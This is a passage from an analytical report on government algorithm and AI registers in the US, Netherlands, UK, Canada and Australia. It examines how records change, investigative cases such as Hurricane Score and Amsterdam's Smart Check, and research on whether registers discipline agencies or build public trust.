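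An agency can also switch off questions by changing a system's classification. In 2024 agencies labelled systems as rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. In 2025 OMB merged the first two labels into "high-impact", and only deployed systems with that label had to answer questions on testing, monitoring and appeals. A system could also be "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which meant that it belonged to a type that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency had decided otherwise. The study found 272 matched systems that agencies had rated rights- or safety-impacting in 2024:

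| Classification in 2025 | Systems | Did the agency have to give a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 228 | No |
| Presumed high-impact, but not high-impact | 16 | Yes |
| Not high-impact | 28 | No, and 18 records gave none |

44 systems, about one in six, left the top category, and most of their records had no reason or only a template sentence. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its systems in the "presumed" category, stating that the output was not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. One of them was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial tool for looking people up. The department described the tool's output identically in both years. It left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024 and no longer had to answer it in 2025.

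Some of these moves may have been corrections, and the template sentence may be accurate for a search tool that makes no decisions on its own. But readers can't judge a decision from a sentence that would fit any of 32 systems. Agencies also moved 13 systems into the top category that they had rated as neither rights- nor safety-impacting. The study recommends that whenever a system enters or leaves the top category, its record give the old and new labels, the responsible office and the evidence. The record should also state whether the system, the criteria or only the record itself had changed.

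Agencies can also overwrite an answer when neither the question nor the classification has changed. To test for this, the study compared only systems for which agencies had to answer the same question in both years. On four such questions, including what data a system uses and whether that data is personal, records gained about two answers for every one they lost. The Justice Department accounted for 89% of the gains and the Department of Veterans Affairs for 84% of the losses. A new blank may therefore reflect how an agency filled in the form that year rather than a change in the system.

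Register updates can still remove important information. The Care Assessment Needs Score, a Veterans Affairs model, estimates a patient's risk of hospital admission or death. The 2024 record listed race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the model's inputs. In the 2025 record, the department left the questions on data, demographics and personal information blank, with no indication that the model had changed.

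The comparison is weakest on safeguards. Only 26 matched systems had to report on an impact assessment in both years, and nine of those had an answer in the first year but not in the second.

### Changes between the yearly releases

Agencies also edit their own inventories during the year. OMB gave them until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact systems or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed systems. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, which exempted them. The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact systems as not high-impact.

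Some answers left blank in the 2025 release were therefore only late, while other systems met the deadline only formally, because their category changed. Readers can't tell these cases apart in OMB's combined file. The study recommends separate labels for answers that are overdue, forthcoming, secret by law or no longer required.

DHS did not update its inventory until July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the border agency downgraded an identity-checking system for travellers without giving a justification and erased its earlier answers about safeguards. DHS also deleted the record of an assistant that sorted travellers' questions for airport security staff. In another record, it usefully disclosed, though a year late, that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025.

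### Following Hurricane Score

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, began using an algorithm called Hurricane Score in February 2019. It estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely people were to abscond while ICE monitored them outside detention. Nearly 200,000 people were in the monitoring programme in 2024.

The tool was still missing from the DHS inventory in June 2024. *Automating Deportation* (Mao, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a report by immigrant rights campaigners, described it from documents they had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. ICE and its contractor ran the algorithm every week, and officers received an alert when somebody's score changed. The public inventory listed only 23 of the about 42 AI tools that ICE had in May 2024, according to *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026).

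Mao and colleagues also saw DHS add, delete and change records without explanation. In November 2023 a researcher asked why several records from the immigration benefits agency had disappeared. DHS put them back but gave no reason.

DHS's chief AI officer gave more details about Hurricane Score in October 2024, in a reply to one of the campaign groups. Parvini, Burke and Bedayn (2024), in *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants*, reported that the inputs included a person's violations, their time in the programme and whether they had a travel document. The official wrote that the score informed staff but did not itself determine detention. DHS added the tool to its inventory that December.

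The study compares the next two versions of the record:

| | 2024 record | 2025 record |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of error | False positives and bias | False positives only |
| Demographic inputs | Included country of origin | Country of origin no longer listed |
| Contesting a result | A process existed | The law precluded an appeal |

ICE may have removed country of origin from the algorithm, or it may only have stopped listing it, and the record has no explanation. Removing it would have been an important change, because people with otherwise similar histories could have received different scores for coming from different countries. The two answers on appeals may describe the same arrangement, because they respond to differently worded questions. OMB asked about a "fallback and escalation process" in 2024 and an appeal process in 2025.

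Hurricane Score was numbered DHS-2408 in the department's own 2024 inventory, and the study gives the same number for its 2025 record. Only OMB's combined 2024 file left out the number. OMB could have saved researchers a lot of work by keeping that column.

DHS marked Hurricane Score as retired in July 2026. FedScoop reports no official reason, and a Brookings Institution researcher guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as intended. "Retired" can be misleading. *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory* (Shah, 2025) found that DHS had used the word both for tools it had stopped using and for tools it had decided were not AI. In August 2026, Mackler described Hurricane Score as "previously used", which suggests that ICE did stop using it.

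Mackler also describes a feedback loop. The algorithm's inputs included how closely ICE was already monitoring a person, so stricter monitoring made a high score more likely, and a high score could justify even stricter monitoring. Readers might not have noticed this from a complete list of inputs, because they would also have needed to know how ICE acted on the scores.

### When outsiders keep the history

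Other official documents can fill some of the gaps. US agencies publish notices about databases whose records they retrieve by name or another personal identifier, and they need approval before collecting information from the public through forms and surveys. *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (Lurie, Fauser and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI inventory with these notices and the approval requests, and matched inventory records from 2024 with those from 2025.

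A database notice could help readers work out what data a system uses after an agency has blanked that field. *Palimpsestic Accountability* reports that this was difficult in practice because systems had no lasting identifiers and the three sources described them at different levels of detail. For instance, one notice may cover a large database that several AI tools use. The inventory's yearly cycle also made it hard to match the timing of changes across the sources.

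In Australia, an independent website now records changes to federal agencies' AI transparency statements. The site can't track individual systems, but it is useful because the statements are scattered across agencies' websites and often hard to find, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) collected 101 of them, but only at one point in time.

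APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education* page lists three substantial changes since November 2025. In April 2026 the department dropped a promise that people contacting it would not deal with a chatbot, and stated that it did not use AI for automated decision-making. In October it stated instead that AI does not make final decisions, and disclosed that AI supports decision-making. It also stated that it ran no AI service that dealt directly with the public. Someone reading only the October version would not know that the department had narrowed its earlier assurance.

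An AI model writes the tracker's summaries, and they need checking. The April and October summaries both list the removal of a ban on combining AI with automated decision programs, but the department could hardly have removed it twice without restoring it in between. Readers can check the summaries against the changed wording, which the site also shows.

### Canada's second register

Canada's second AI Register is due by the end of 2026 and will replace the first, which the government called a "minimum viable product". *Palimpsestic Accountability*, which cites the government's plan as of 2 November 2026, describes the new register as still to come.

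Readers will first need to check whether the updated register still includes all 409 original systems. A new total of 500 could mean that departments had added 91 systems, or that they had removed 250 and added 341. About 180 of the original systems were in development. If departments abandon these at the same rate as the American ones, they will have dropped roughly 40 within a year. The register should keep those records and mark them as retired.

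The Treasury Board could also publish a list of the questions it has added, removed or reworded. Without one, readers could mistake a new field for a new safeguard. For example, if the new record for the border agency's SSAName3 describes how officers check a match, which the first record barely did, it should also give the date those checks began. Anyone who wants to make these comparisons should download the 2025 file before the new register replaces it.

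## How journalists, researchers and lawyers have used registers

An investigator can use a record as a lead, as evidence, or as something to check against other documents. To judge how useful registers have been, take a published case and ask which of these applies:

- The register started the inquiry, because the investigators first learned of the system or the problem from a record.
- It supplied a fact that other sources lacked.
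- It confirmed something the investigators already knew.
- It played no part.

Investigators don't list everything they read, so "none documented" in the table means only that their published accounts don't credit a register.

| Case | How the main finding came out | The register's part |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in Amsterdam's Smart Check | Public records request, then tests of the model | None documented |
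| Rotterdam's welfare fraud model | Material from the city, some of it sent by accident | None documented |
| Dutch fraud scorecard, still in use inside another product | Four months of information requests | None documented |
| Britain's model for benefit advances | Annual accounts, then an information request | None, as the record came later |
| A regulator's check on the same model | Site visit and classified data | Confirmed |
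| Canada's visitor visa triage | Published AIA and peer review, compared with applicants' posts | Supplied facts |
| Court challenge over Canada's Chinook software | Evidence about one visa officer's decision | None documented |
| Conflicting US ratings of a prisoner risk tool | US federal inventory | Supplied facts |
| An English council's automatic refusals of bigger bins | ATRS record | Started the inquiry |

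### Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that staff should investigate. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the system with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The investigation appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). After a public records request, the city gave the reporters several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the newsroom had fought for over a year to get such material in other investigations and was surprised when Amsterdam complied immediately.

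The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and the model scored each application on 15 characteristics. In the first tests, it wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city then changed how much weight each past case carried in training, and the gap nearly disappeared. But when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

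The reporters don't credit the register with any of this. Lighthouse dates its request to January 2023 in one passage and to spring 2023 in another. The city submitted Smart Check to the register that spring, so it is unclear whether the request or the submission came first. City council members might have benefited more from an early record. They heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to begin, although the city had started designing the model in 2019.

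The Algorithm Register's record, *Researchworthiness* (a machine-translated title), gives useful information about the data the model used and the staff who checked its output, and it links to the privacy assessment. But the city still writes there that the model treats groups "more equally" than the existing process and identifies applications for investigation better than staff do. The pilot contradicted the second claim and cast serious doubt on the first. Amsterdam last changed the record in September 2025, three months after the investigation came out, but the record still doesn't include the pilot results.

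The claim about equal treatment was also hard to check from the start, because the record doesn't define it. Lighthouse calculated four common measures for the city's original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants that it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate that it flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
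| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants do worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a reasonable choice, but when groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, correcting one measure generally makes another worse. The correction for nationality also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

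A record could let readers make these comparisons themselves. For each group, the city would need to publish only how many people the model flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, passed correctly and passed wrongly. Anyone could calculate all four measures from those counts.

### Earlier Dutch cases

Rotterdam used a machine learning model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained enough material to examine all 315 inputs, which included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective judgements. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that city officials had sent the reporters key information by accident. Lighthouse also reports that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Even a complete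 register entry could not have included results from such a test, but an empty field for bias testing might have prompted someone to ask about it.

Another investigation concerned a fraud scorecard that Dutch municipalities had used for years. It treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as signs of risk. The scorecard was officially phased out nationally in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* shows that several municipalities kept using DPS-Matrix, a product with the same scoring method. Someone searching a register for the scorecard's name would probably have missed this. They would have needed a record for DPS-Matrix that described where its method came from.

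The reporters found a similar case of reuse in projects that looked for benefit fraud in particular neighbourhoods. Government project plans listed warning signs such as a single mother having a baby while on welfare. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* explains that the plans also mentioned a risk model for flagging suspicious addresses, which turned out to be the algorithm from the childcare benefits scandal. After months of reporting, the government announced that it would halt all such projects, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust*. The harm came partly from the choice of neighbourhoods, which a record describing only the algorithm would have left out.

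### Britain's model for benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for those on low incomes or out of work, can ask for an advance before their first payment. DWP, the benefits department, uses a machine learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent, and an official then decides whether to pay. The public learned about it in stages:

| Date | What came out | Source |
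|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | DWP was testing machine learning to detect fraud | Its annual accounts |
| December 2024 | The model selected people from some groups more than others | Information request by the Public Law Project |
| July 2025 | A longer fairness assessment | DWP's own publication |
| December 2025 | A description of the system | ATRS record |

DWP's accounts were the first confirmation that it used machine learning for this purpose, according to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*. The legal charity later obtained an internal DWP analysis from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP had not analysed race or sex, and it saw no immediate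 concerns about unfair treatment because staff make every decision.

DWP had blacked out parts of the analysis, so readers could not tell which age groups or nationalities the model selected more often. Later summaries left out some of this uncertainty. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Bias in UK's AI System for Detecting Benefits Fraud* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the system as unfairly targeting minorities. The disparities alone don't prove that, because groups can differ in how often their requests are fraudulent. But as with other tools that choose cases for staff, uneven selection can't be corrected by reviewing the selected cases fairly.

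Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* found one of the missing details in the 2025 assessment, where DWP acknowledged that the model was more likely to refer people from outside the UK than UK nationals. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch based on internal documents, states that the model profiles around a million people a year and that DWP went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

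The ATRS record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, appeared about a year after the first bias story and almost three and a half years after the accounts. DWP withheld 17 fields, including the scale of use, the model's design and the data behind it, under the Freedom of Information Act's law enforcement exemption. The passage on the size of the fraud problem repeats DWP's fairness assessment of the model almost word for word. As a safeguard, according to the record, officials receive a mix of high-risk requests and a randomly chosen control group, without being told which ones the model selected. DWP presents the official's decision as the ultimate safeguard, but entered "N/A" under required training.

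The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees how UK public bodies respect the rights of EU citizens who stayed after Brexit, has since used this record in looking into whether the model discriminated by nationality. According to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), its staff visited DWP, saw classified information and were satisfied that the model did not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. DWP also pointed them to its ATRS record. The IMA closed the case in August 2026 without further action.

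It listed the ATRS record among assurances from "other organisations", alongside a report by the National Audit Office. That gives the record too much weight, because DWP wrote it and the public version withholds most of the fields that would help someone check whether nationality, or a close substitute, is among the inputs. The visit and the classified data were much better evidence. Removing nationality from the inputs also doesn't guarantee equal referral rates, because other facts about a claim may be more common among people from abroad.

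### Visa triage in Canada

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses a system based on past data to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) drew about half its evidence from the system's published algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) and the National Research Council's peer review. Without these documents, the researchers would have known far less about how the system works.

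The two documents explain that:

- the system sorts applications by complexity and can approve an applicant's eligibility, but cannot refuse anyone
- an officer makes every refusal and the final decision on each application
- officers don't know the sorting rules or see the system's analysis
- the model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests
- the reviewers recommended trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain

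Some of what an applicant would most want to know is missing. IRCC rates the model as easy to interpret but doesn't explain which facts about an applicant the model uses, or how the sorting affects waiting times. Many of the documents it lists on bias testing and data quality are not public. The form also encourages short answers, since only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long explanation.

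The researchers compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. One user wrote that Canada had refused a friend a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend had reported having C$1,500 for the stay, and the refusal letter gave insufficient funds as a reason. Other users shared waiting times and tried to guess whether having a US visa would speed up their applications. The study concludes that applicants have to rely on one another to work out the criteria, even though IRCC has published detailed documents about the system.

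That conclusion is persuasive, but the posts don't show how the triage system affected anyone. Applicants rarely mentioned algorithms, and an officer working without one can also write a weak refusal letter. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that the study used thousands of posts, but only about 5% of them, roughly 160, were in the groups that the researchers linked directly to visitor visas and read closely.

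IRCC rated the effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", partly because the system never refuses anyone. But applicants it approves have passed the eligibility stage, while the others go to an officer who may refuse them. A reader would need each group's refusal rates and waiting times to judge how much this matters, and Das and colleagues found neither in the AIA.

Lawyers had started investigating IRCC's software separately. Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* reports that Will Tao and a colleague, Moayyed, first learned about Chinook, an Excel-based tool that condenses applications for officers, and then about the triage system and a tool for spotting high-risk applications. They eventually set up their own monitoring organisation. Tao's master's thesis in law, *Fair Process* (2025), uses immigration as a case study of automated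 decisions by Canadian public bodies.

Knowing that a tool exists has not been enough to win in court. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* describes Haghshenas v Canada, in which a man challenged the refusal of his work permit on the grounds that IRCC had used Chinook. The judge rejected the argument because the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision, and the court's task was to review whether that decision was reasonable, regardless of the software used. According to the article, the ruling still allows challenges with more specific evidence.

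Such evidence may be especially hard to find for visa triage. IRCC hides the sorting rules from officers so that the system won't influence them, so an officer's notes are unlikely to mention how the system sorted the application. A lawyer can learn from a published AIA to request that information separately, but the AIA doesn't show what happened in the client's case.

IRCC also lists its triage tools in the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*. The list shows a completed AIA for visitor visa applications from abroad, but marks the assessment as "Not required" for applications made inside Canada, where the tool uses only rules that officers wrote. Because this decision is public, people can dispute whether officers' rules need less scrutiny, and a lawyer could ask for the rules themselves.

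### Registers compiled by outsiders

Campaigners and researchers have sometimes compiled their own lists when the official one had little in it. Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023) launched that February with 41 British tools, when the government's ATRS repository had six. It covers police forces and the Ministry of Defence as well as the big departments, and it flags tools that have had no privacy or equality assessment.

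By August 2024 it had 55 tools. Stuart, in *Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making*, a post on a forum for welfare rights advisers, gives the group's figures:

- It rated 38 of the tools as low transparency, 16 as medium and one as high.
- For 83.6%, or 46 tools, it needed information requests to discover the tool or to understand it better.
- For 49.1%, or 27 tools, there was a public assessment of the effects on groups such as disabled people.

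The 83.6% figure is good evidence that official publication was inadequate, but it counts both tools that nobody outside knew about and tools that needed further explanation. The number discovered through the requests could be much smaller.

An outside register is hard to keep up to date. The Public Law Project's list had 55 tools in October 2023 and the same number ten months later. Its compilers depend on agencies answering them, and they can't easily tell when an agency has stopped using a tool. But they can include systems that agencies would rather not publicise and add their own judgement of them. The forum thread also quotes an August 2024 Guardian article that described the government's promise to publish its tools as a victory for campaigners.

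In Canada, Joanna Redden used information requests to map how the government used large data sets, years before there was a federal AI Register. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das and colleagues cite her work among the research that found public-sector algorithms hard to trace. In Australia, the independent APS AI Tracker keeps information that agencies delete. When the federal education department removed its examples of AI use in April 2026, the tracker still listed them, including sorting correspondence and reviewing legal documents. The department had also disclosed that it now kept an internal register of its AI uses, so a researcher could request that document by name.

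### Cases where the register was the evidence

Registers have been most useful for questions about a whole government, such as which supplier appears most often across departments. A journalist can't answer that from one leaked document. In Canada's AI Register, Das and colleagues traced 46 systems to Microsoft, the most common supplier. They also found that CANChat, an assistant from the federal broadcasting regulator, had spread to several other departments. An auditor could use both findings to identify where one fault might affect many offices, though neither shows that anything went wrong.

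The US federal inventory has revealed more troubling facts. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* reports that two agencies rated PATTERN, a tool that estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend, differently in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs rated it high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. Agencies had also set up sufficient staff training for only 18.1% of high-impact uses. FedScoop's reporting on Homeland Security's downgraded systems, covered earlier, also began with the inventory.

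Counts from registers need careful interpretation, however. The study cites news reports that federal AI uses had more than doubled in a year, but the number of uses listed in the files it analysed grew by only 69%. The reporters may have started from an earlier, smaller count for 2024. Legislators and auditors have also used registers mainly to count and check records. Britain's Public Accounts Committee, for example, criticised the government for having only 33 records.

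Much of the press coverage of the ATRS has been routine. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reports a batch of new records, quotes two ministers, and repeats the assurance that trained staff are behind the final decision in every case, without testing it against a record. PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) looks more closely and picks out a tool at West Berkshire Council that automatically rules out ineligible applicants for a larger bin. A reporter could search the repository for the same wording in records on benefits or housing, where the decisions matter more.

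### Where a record helps an investigation

Investigations of this kind usually go through four steps:

1. The investigators learn that a system exists, from a record, a set of accounts, a tip or another agency's mistake.
2. They ask the agency for documents.
3. They use disclosed or leaked documents to find out how the system works and what the agency knew.
4. They test the system, or persuade the agency to run tests for them.

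A record could provide the first step, though it seldom has. It is probably most useful at the second, because a request about one named system is harder to refuse on grounds of cost than one about all of an agency's AI. The Scottish Government refused a broad request on those grounds.

DWP's record shows how much more precise the request can be. Because it mentions the control group, a requester could ask for:

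- how many high-risk requests and how many control requests officials reviewed in 2024–25
- how many of each they declined
- the same figures by nationality, age and disability

The answers would put in context DWP's main claim, that the model is "around 3 times more effective" than random selection. Suppose officials declined 10 of 1,000 control requests and 30 of 1,000 high-risk ones. The claim would be true, but 970 of the people the model flagged would have faced an unnecessary delay. DWP might refuse to answer, as it did for the withheld fields. But the law enforcement exemption is subject to a public interest test, so the requester could argue that the public needs these totals and that they reveal little to fraudsters.

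Records also help when they mention other documents, because an agency can't easily deny having a document it has listed publicly. Smart Check's record mentions a human rights assessment without linking to it, and IRCC's AIA mentions bias tests that the department has not published.

The last two steps need much more than a record. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving Lighthouse Reports individual applicants' data, so the city ran the reporters' tests and returned only totals. This was slow and required Lighthouse to trust the city, which couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Suppliers can also refuse to help. Amnesty International, writing for the investigative journalism network GIJN, describes a two-year investigation of Denmark's benefits system that began with desk research. One of the companies involved declined to discuss its contracts because of confidentiality.

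### Whether registers are simply too young

Most of the harmful systems described here became known through sources other than registers, mainly information requests, leaked or accidentally released documents, and official accounts. Likewise, campaigners obtained documents about Hurricane Score, the US immigration algorithm, before it appeared in the inventory.

Defenders of registers can fairly reply that reporters could not have used records that did not yet exist. The Dutch national register opened only three months before the Rotterdam investigation came out, and the ATRS had six records at the time. Investigations like these take a year or more, so any that began with a 2025 record may only now be reaching publication.

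The age of the registers is only part of the explanation. Amsterdam had kept a register since 2020 when it developed Smart Check, and DWP could have published a voluntary record for its model at any time after disclosing it in its accounts. Both agencies had done bias tests whose results would have interested the public, but people first learned of those results through a newspaper or a campaign group's information request. An agency has an incentive to delay publishing a record that will attract criticism, and more experience with registers won't remove it.

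The reply would be easier to judge if governments measured how people use registers. Digital Government's account of the Dutch register gives the number of records and a target of 1,600 for 2026, but no visitor figures. The ministry could publish page views for each record, and agencies could count the information requests and court cases that cite one.

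## What registers do for the public and for the agencies that fill them in

A register could do some good even if hardly anyone reads it, because an agency has to find out about its own systems before it can describe them. Esther Nieuwenhuizen of Utrecht University studied this in the Netherlands by analysing 33 policy documents and interviewing 27 people from oversight authorities, watchdog groups and public bodies that publish records. In *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) concludes that registers do little for transparency at present but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the agencies that fill them in.

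The first half of that verdict rests on the findings that agencies were selective about what they disclosed and that neither the oversight authorities nor the watchdogs found the registers useful. Peljto and colleagues cite the study's figures that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of records included a fundamental rights assessment. The 5% figure may be less bad than it looks, because something like a list of lampposts doesn't need such an assessment.

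Part of the problem seems to be that nobody had settled what the registers were for. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023) presented interim results from 20 of the interviews. One interviewee recalled that the original goal was to let citizens verify that algorithms did not discriminate unlawfully, but said it had become "so watered down" that they no longer knew what information would achieve it. Readers also wanted different things. One mainly wanted to know whether an agency ran algorithms at all, while another asked about maintenance, regular checks and energy use.

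### How filling in a form could discipline an agency

The second half of the verdict concerns what Nieuwenhuizen calls a disciplining effect. Martijn van Vliet, her co-presenter, studied six Dutch public organisations and divided their work on a register into six steps. Staff could discover a problem at almost any of them:

1. **Inventory.** Someone asks every team which systems it uses, and may hear about tools that the central office had never heard of.
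2. **Risk classification.** To judge how much a system affects people, staff have to work out what the agency does with its output.
3. **Internal registration.** Someone collects the documents. If no manager will own the system, or nobody can find its legal basis or privacy assessment, colleagues now know about the gap.
4. **Review.** Staff rewrite the text for outsiders and consider whether any details would help people cheat the system.
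5. **Publication.** Outsiders can now ask about anything in the record, or anything missing from it.
6. **Maintenance.** Someone has to keep the record up to date until the agency retires the system.

An official who finds no assessment at the third step can commission one, propose that the agency stop using the system, or leave the field empty, as Amsterdam did in its record for a face-comparison system. The form may expose a missing assessment, but somebody with authority still has to act on it.

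Agencies might also behave better because outsiders could be watching. One of Nieuwenhuizen's interviewees expected this to have "only advantages", and the presentation compares it to a panopticon, a prison where inmates behave because a guard might be looking. Floridi made the same argument in 2020 in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, writing that it did not matter whether anyone actually checked the registers.

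Which of these explanations is right matters in practice. If the benefit comes from gathering the information, an agency could get most of that benefit from an unpublished internal list. If it comes from officials expecting outsiders to read the register, they have to keep believing that those readers exist, and they may stop after several years without a single question.

The experience of the Dutch consumer and markets regulator, ACM, offers some support for the first explanation. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), ACM's algorithm governance specialist describes almost two years of work with the national register, where ACM had 15 records. The specialist says registering made staff ask what they counted as an algorithm and prompted them to update and expand their internal register. This account of the inventory step is believable, but it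 is the agency's own, published on a government website, and it includes no example of an algorithm that ACM corrected or abandoned as a result.

Amsterdam's experience is harder to interpret. An official there told Digital Government that openness pushes an organisation "to stay critical". The city also adopted a governance framework in 2020 with checks for privacy, bias and legality, and those checks might have had the same effect without a register.

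Rotterdam also had a register, with less encouraging results. According to Gemeente.nu, the city's auditors found internal oversight weak and could not tell how officials had arrived at their risk ratings. In a document on how it governs algorithms, the city government (Gemeente Rotterdam) acknowledges that the quality of the register's fields needed to improve, and that it did not yet have a good enough view of how it re-evaluated systems after launch. The register may have helped, but it did not fix the city's weak oversight.

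Differences between agencies may explain the mixed results. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* distinguishes organisations that treat the register as "just an endpoint" from those that use it to govern their systems. A team that writes its record after making every important decision can change little about the system. *Realizing the Accountability of Algorithms in the Public Sector*, another study from Utrecht University, found that register practices varied and were rarely mature. *Defining and Implementing Algorithm Registers* (van Vliet, Schuitemaker and colleagues, 2024) found that a lack of government guidance made the work harder, and proposes a standard process.

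Registration also takes time away from other work. An interviewee complained that agencies wanted a register without providing the means to maintain it, so it became "a kind of token gesture". *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that keeping records for accountability reshapes an organisation's processes and can bring its own risks. For instance, a team could spend its time on the wording of a safeguard instead of testing whether the safeguard works.

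The disciplining effect is therefore plausible but unproven, and Nieuwenhuizen calls it "potential" in the abstract. Interviews can show that officials believe in the effect, but to show that it happens, researchers would need to count the assessments that agencies commissioned, and the systems they changed or stopped, because of registration. The Dutch interior ministry has asked the government's audit service to examine how agencies experience publishing and how consistently they complete their records. The auditors could collect these counts at the same time.

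### What eight people could learn about Avola

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues at TU Delft tested how much people could learn from a single record. They chose Avola, software that applies the written rules of welfare law. Caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch municipality use it when deciding whether someone is eligible for benefits.

The study had eight participants: four municipal employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office (which mediates between residents and the municipality), and two from civil society groups. Six joined workshops to map the system. The researchers gave them a draft map of Avola and the people and procedures around it, which they had drawn largely from the record. Participants spent 40 minutes correcting the map alone and another 40 comparing notes.

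| Subject | What the record contained | What participants still wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | "Yes" for privacy and for fundamental rights | Who took part, when, what they found, and whether the results still applied to the current software |
| Caseworkers | They make the final decision | Under what conditions they decide, for example how much time they have |
| Complaints | A municipal procedure | How staff handle a complaint in practice |
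| Information requests | Residents can file one | Which department answers |
| Technology | The data and the articles of law that Avola applies | How the software works in practice |

The researchers then merged the six maps and analysed the result with a method from industrial safety that traces how several safeguards can fail together. In one scenario, Avola recommends refusing a benefit because the applicant's details are out of date, a risk that an ombudsman employee had raised. The caseworker could overrule the software, but a participant from a civil society group had pointed out that caseworkers may be short of time and have to justify any departure from its recommendation. If the caseworker accepts the refusal and the applicant complains, the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, according to a municipal employee. If nobody collects these complaints, the same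 error could affect many applicants without anyone noticing a pattern.

A reader could not have worked this out from the record. No single participant supplied all of it either, which is the best argument for reading records in mixed groups. But some of the most important evidence came from the municipality's fundamental rights assessment, which the researchers were allowed to read. It showed that the municipality did not track error rates. Asked how it measured errors, the municipality had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

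That answer also suggests that the disciplining effect is limited. The municipality had done the assessment and could truthfully enter "Yes" in the register, but being asked about errors had not led anyone to count them. De Troya and colleagues think the staff probably lacked the expertise or resources to do the assessment well.

The scenarios are hypothetical. The researchers found no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and they report no wrongful refusals. They didn't involve caseworkers, benefit applicants or the software's developers, any of whom might have ruled out some of the hazards or added others.

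### Do registers increase public trust?

The main British research on this predates the ATRS. For *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), BritainThinks recruited 36 members of the public, and 32 completed three rounds of online tasks and group discussions. Participants considered algorithms used in parking, recruitment and policing, and helped design prototype notices and records.

Hardly any of the participants in BritainThinks' research had known that public bodies used algorithms. Some named supermarket self-checkouts as an example of computer-assisted decisions. After weeks of discussion, participants wanted all the information to be public, but they expected to look at it only if something went wrong for them. They assumed that journalists, researchers and other experts would check it for them. BritainThinks concluded that publishing the information might raise understanding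 and trust slightly, and that signs, letters and local announcements would do more.

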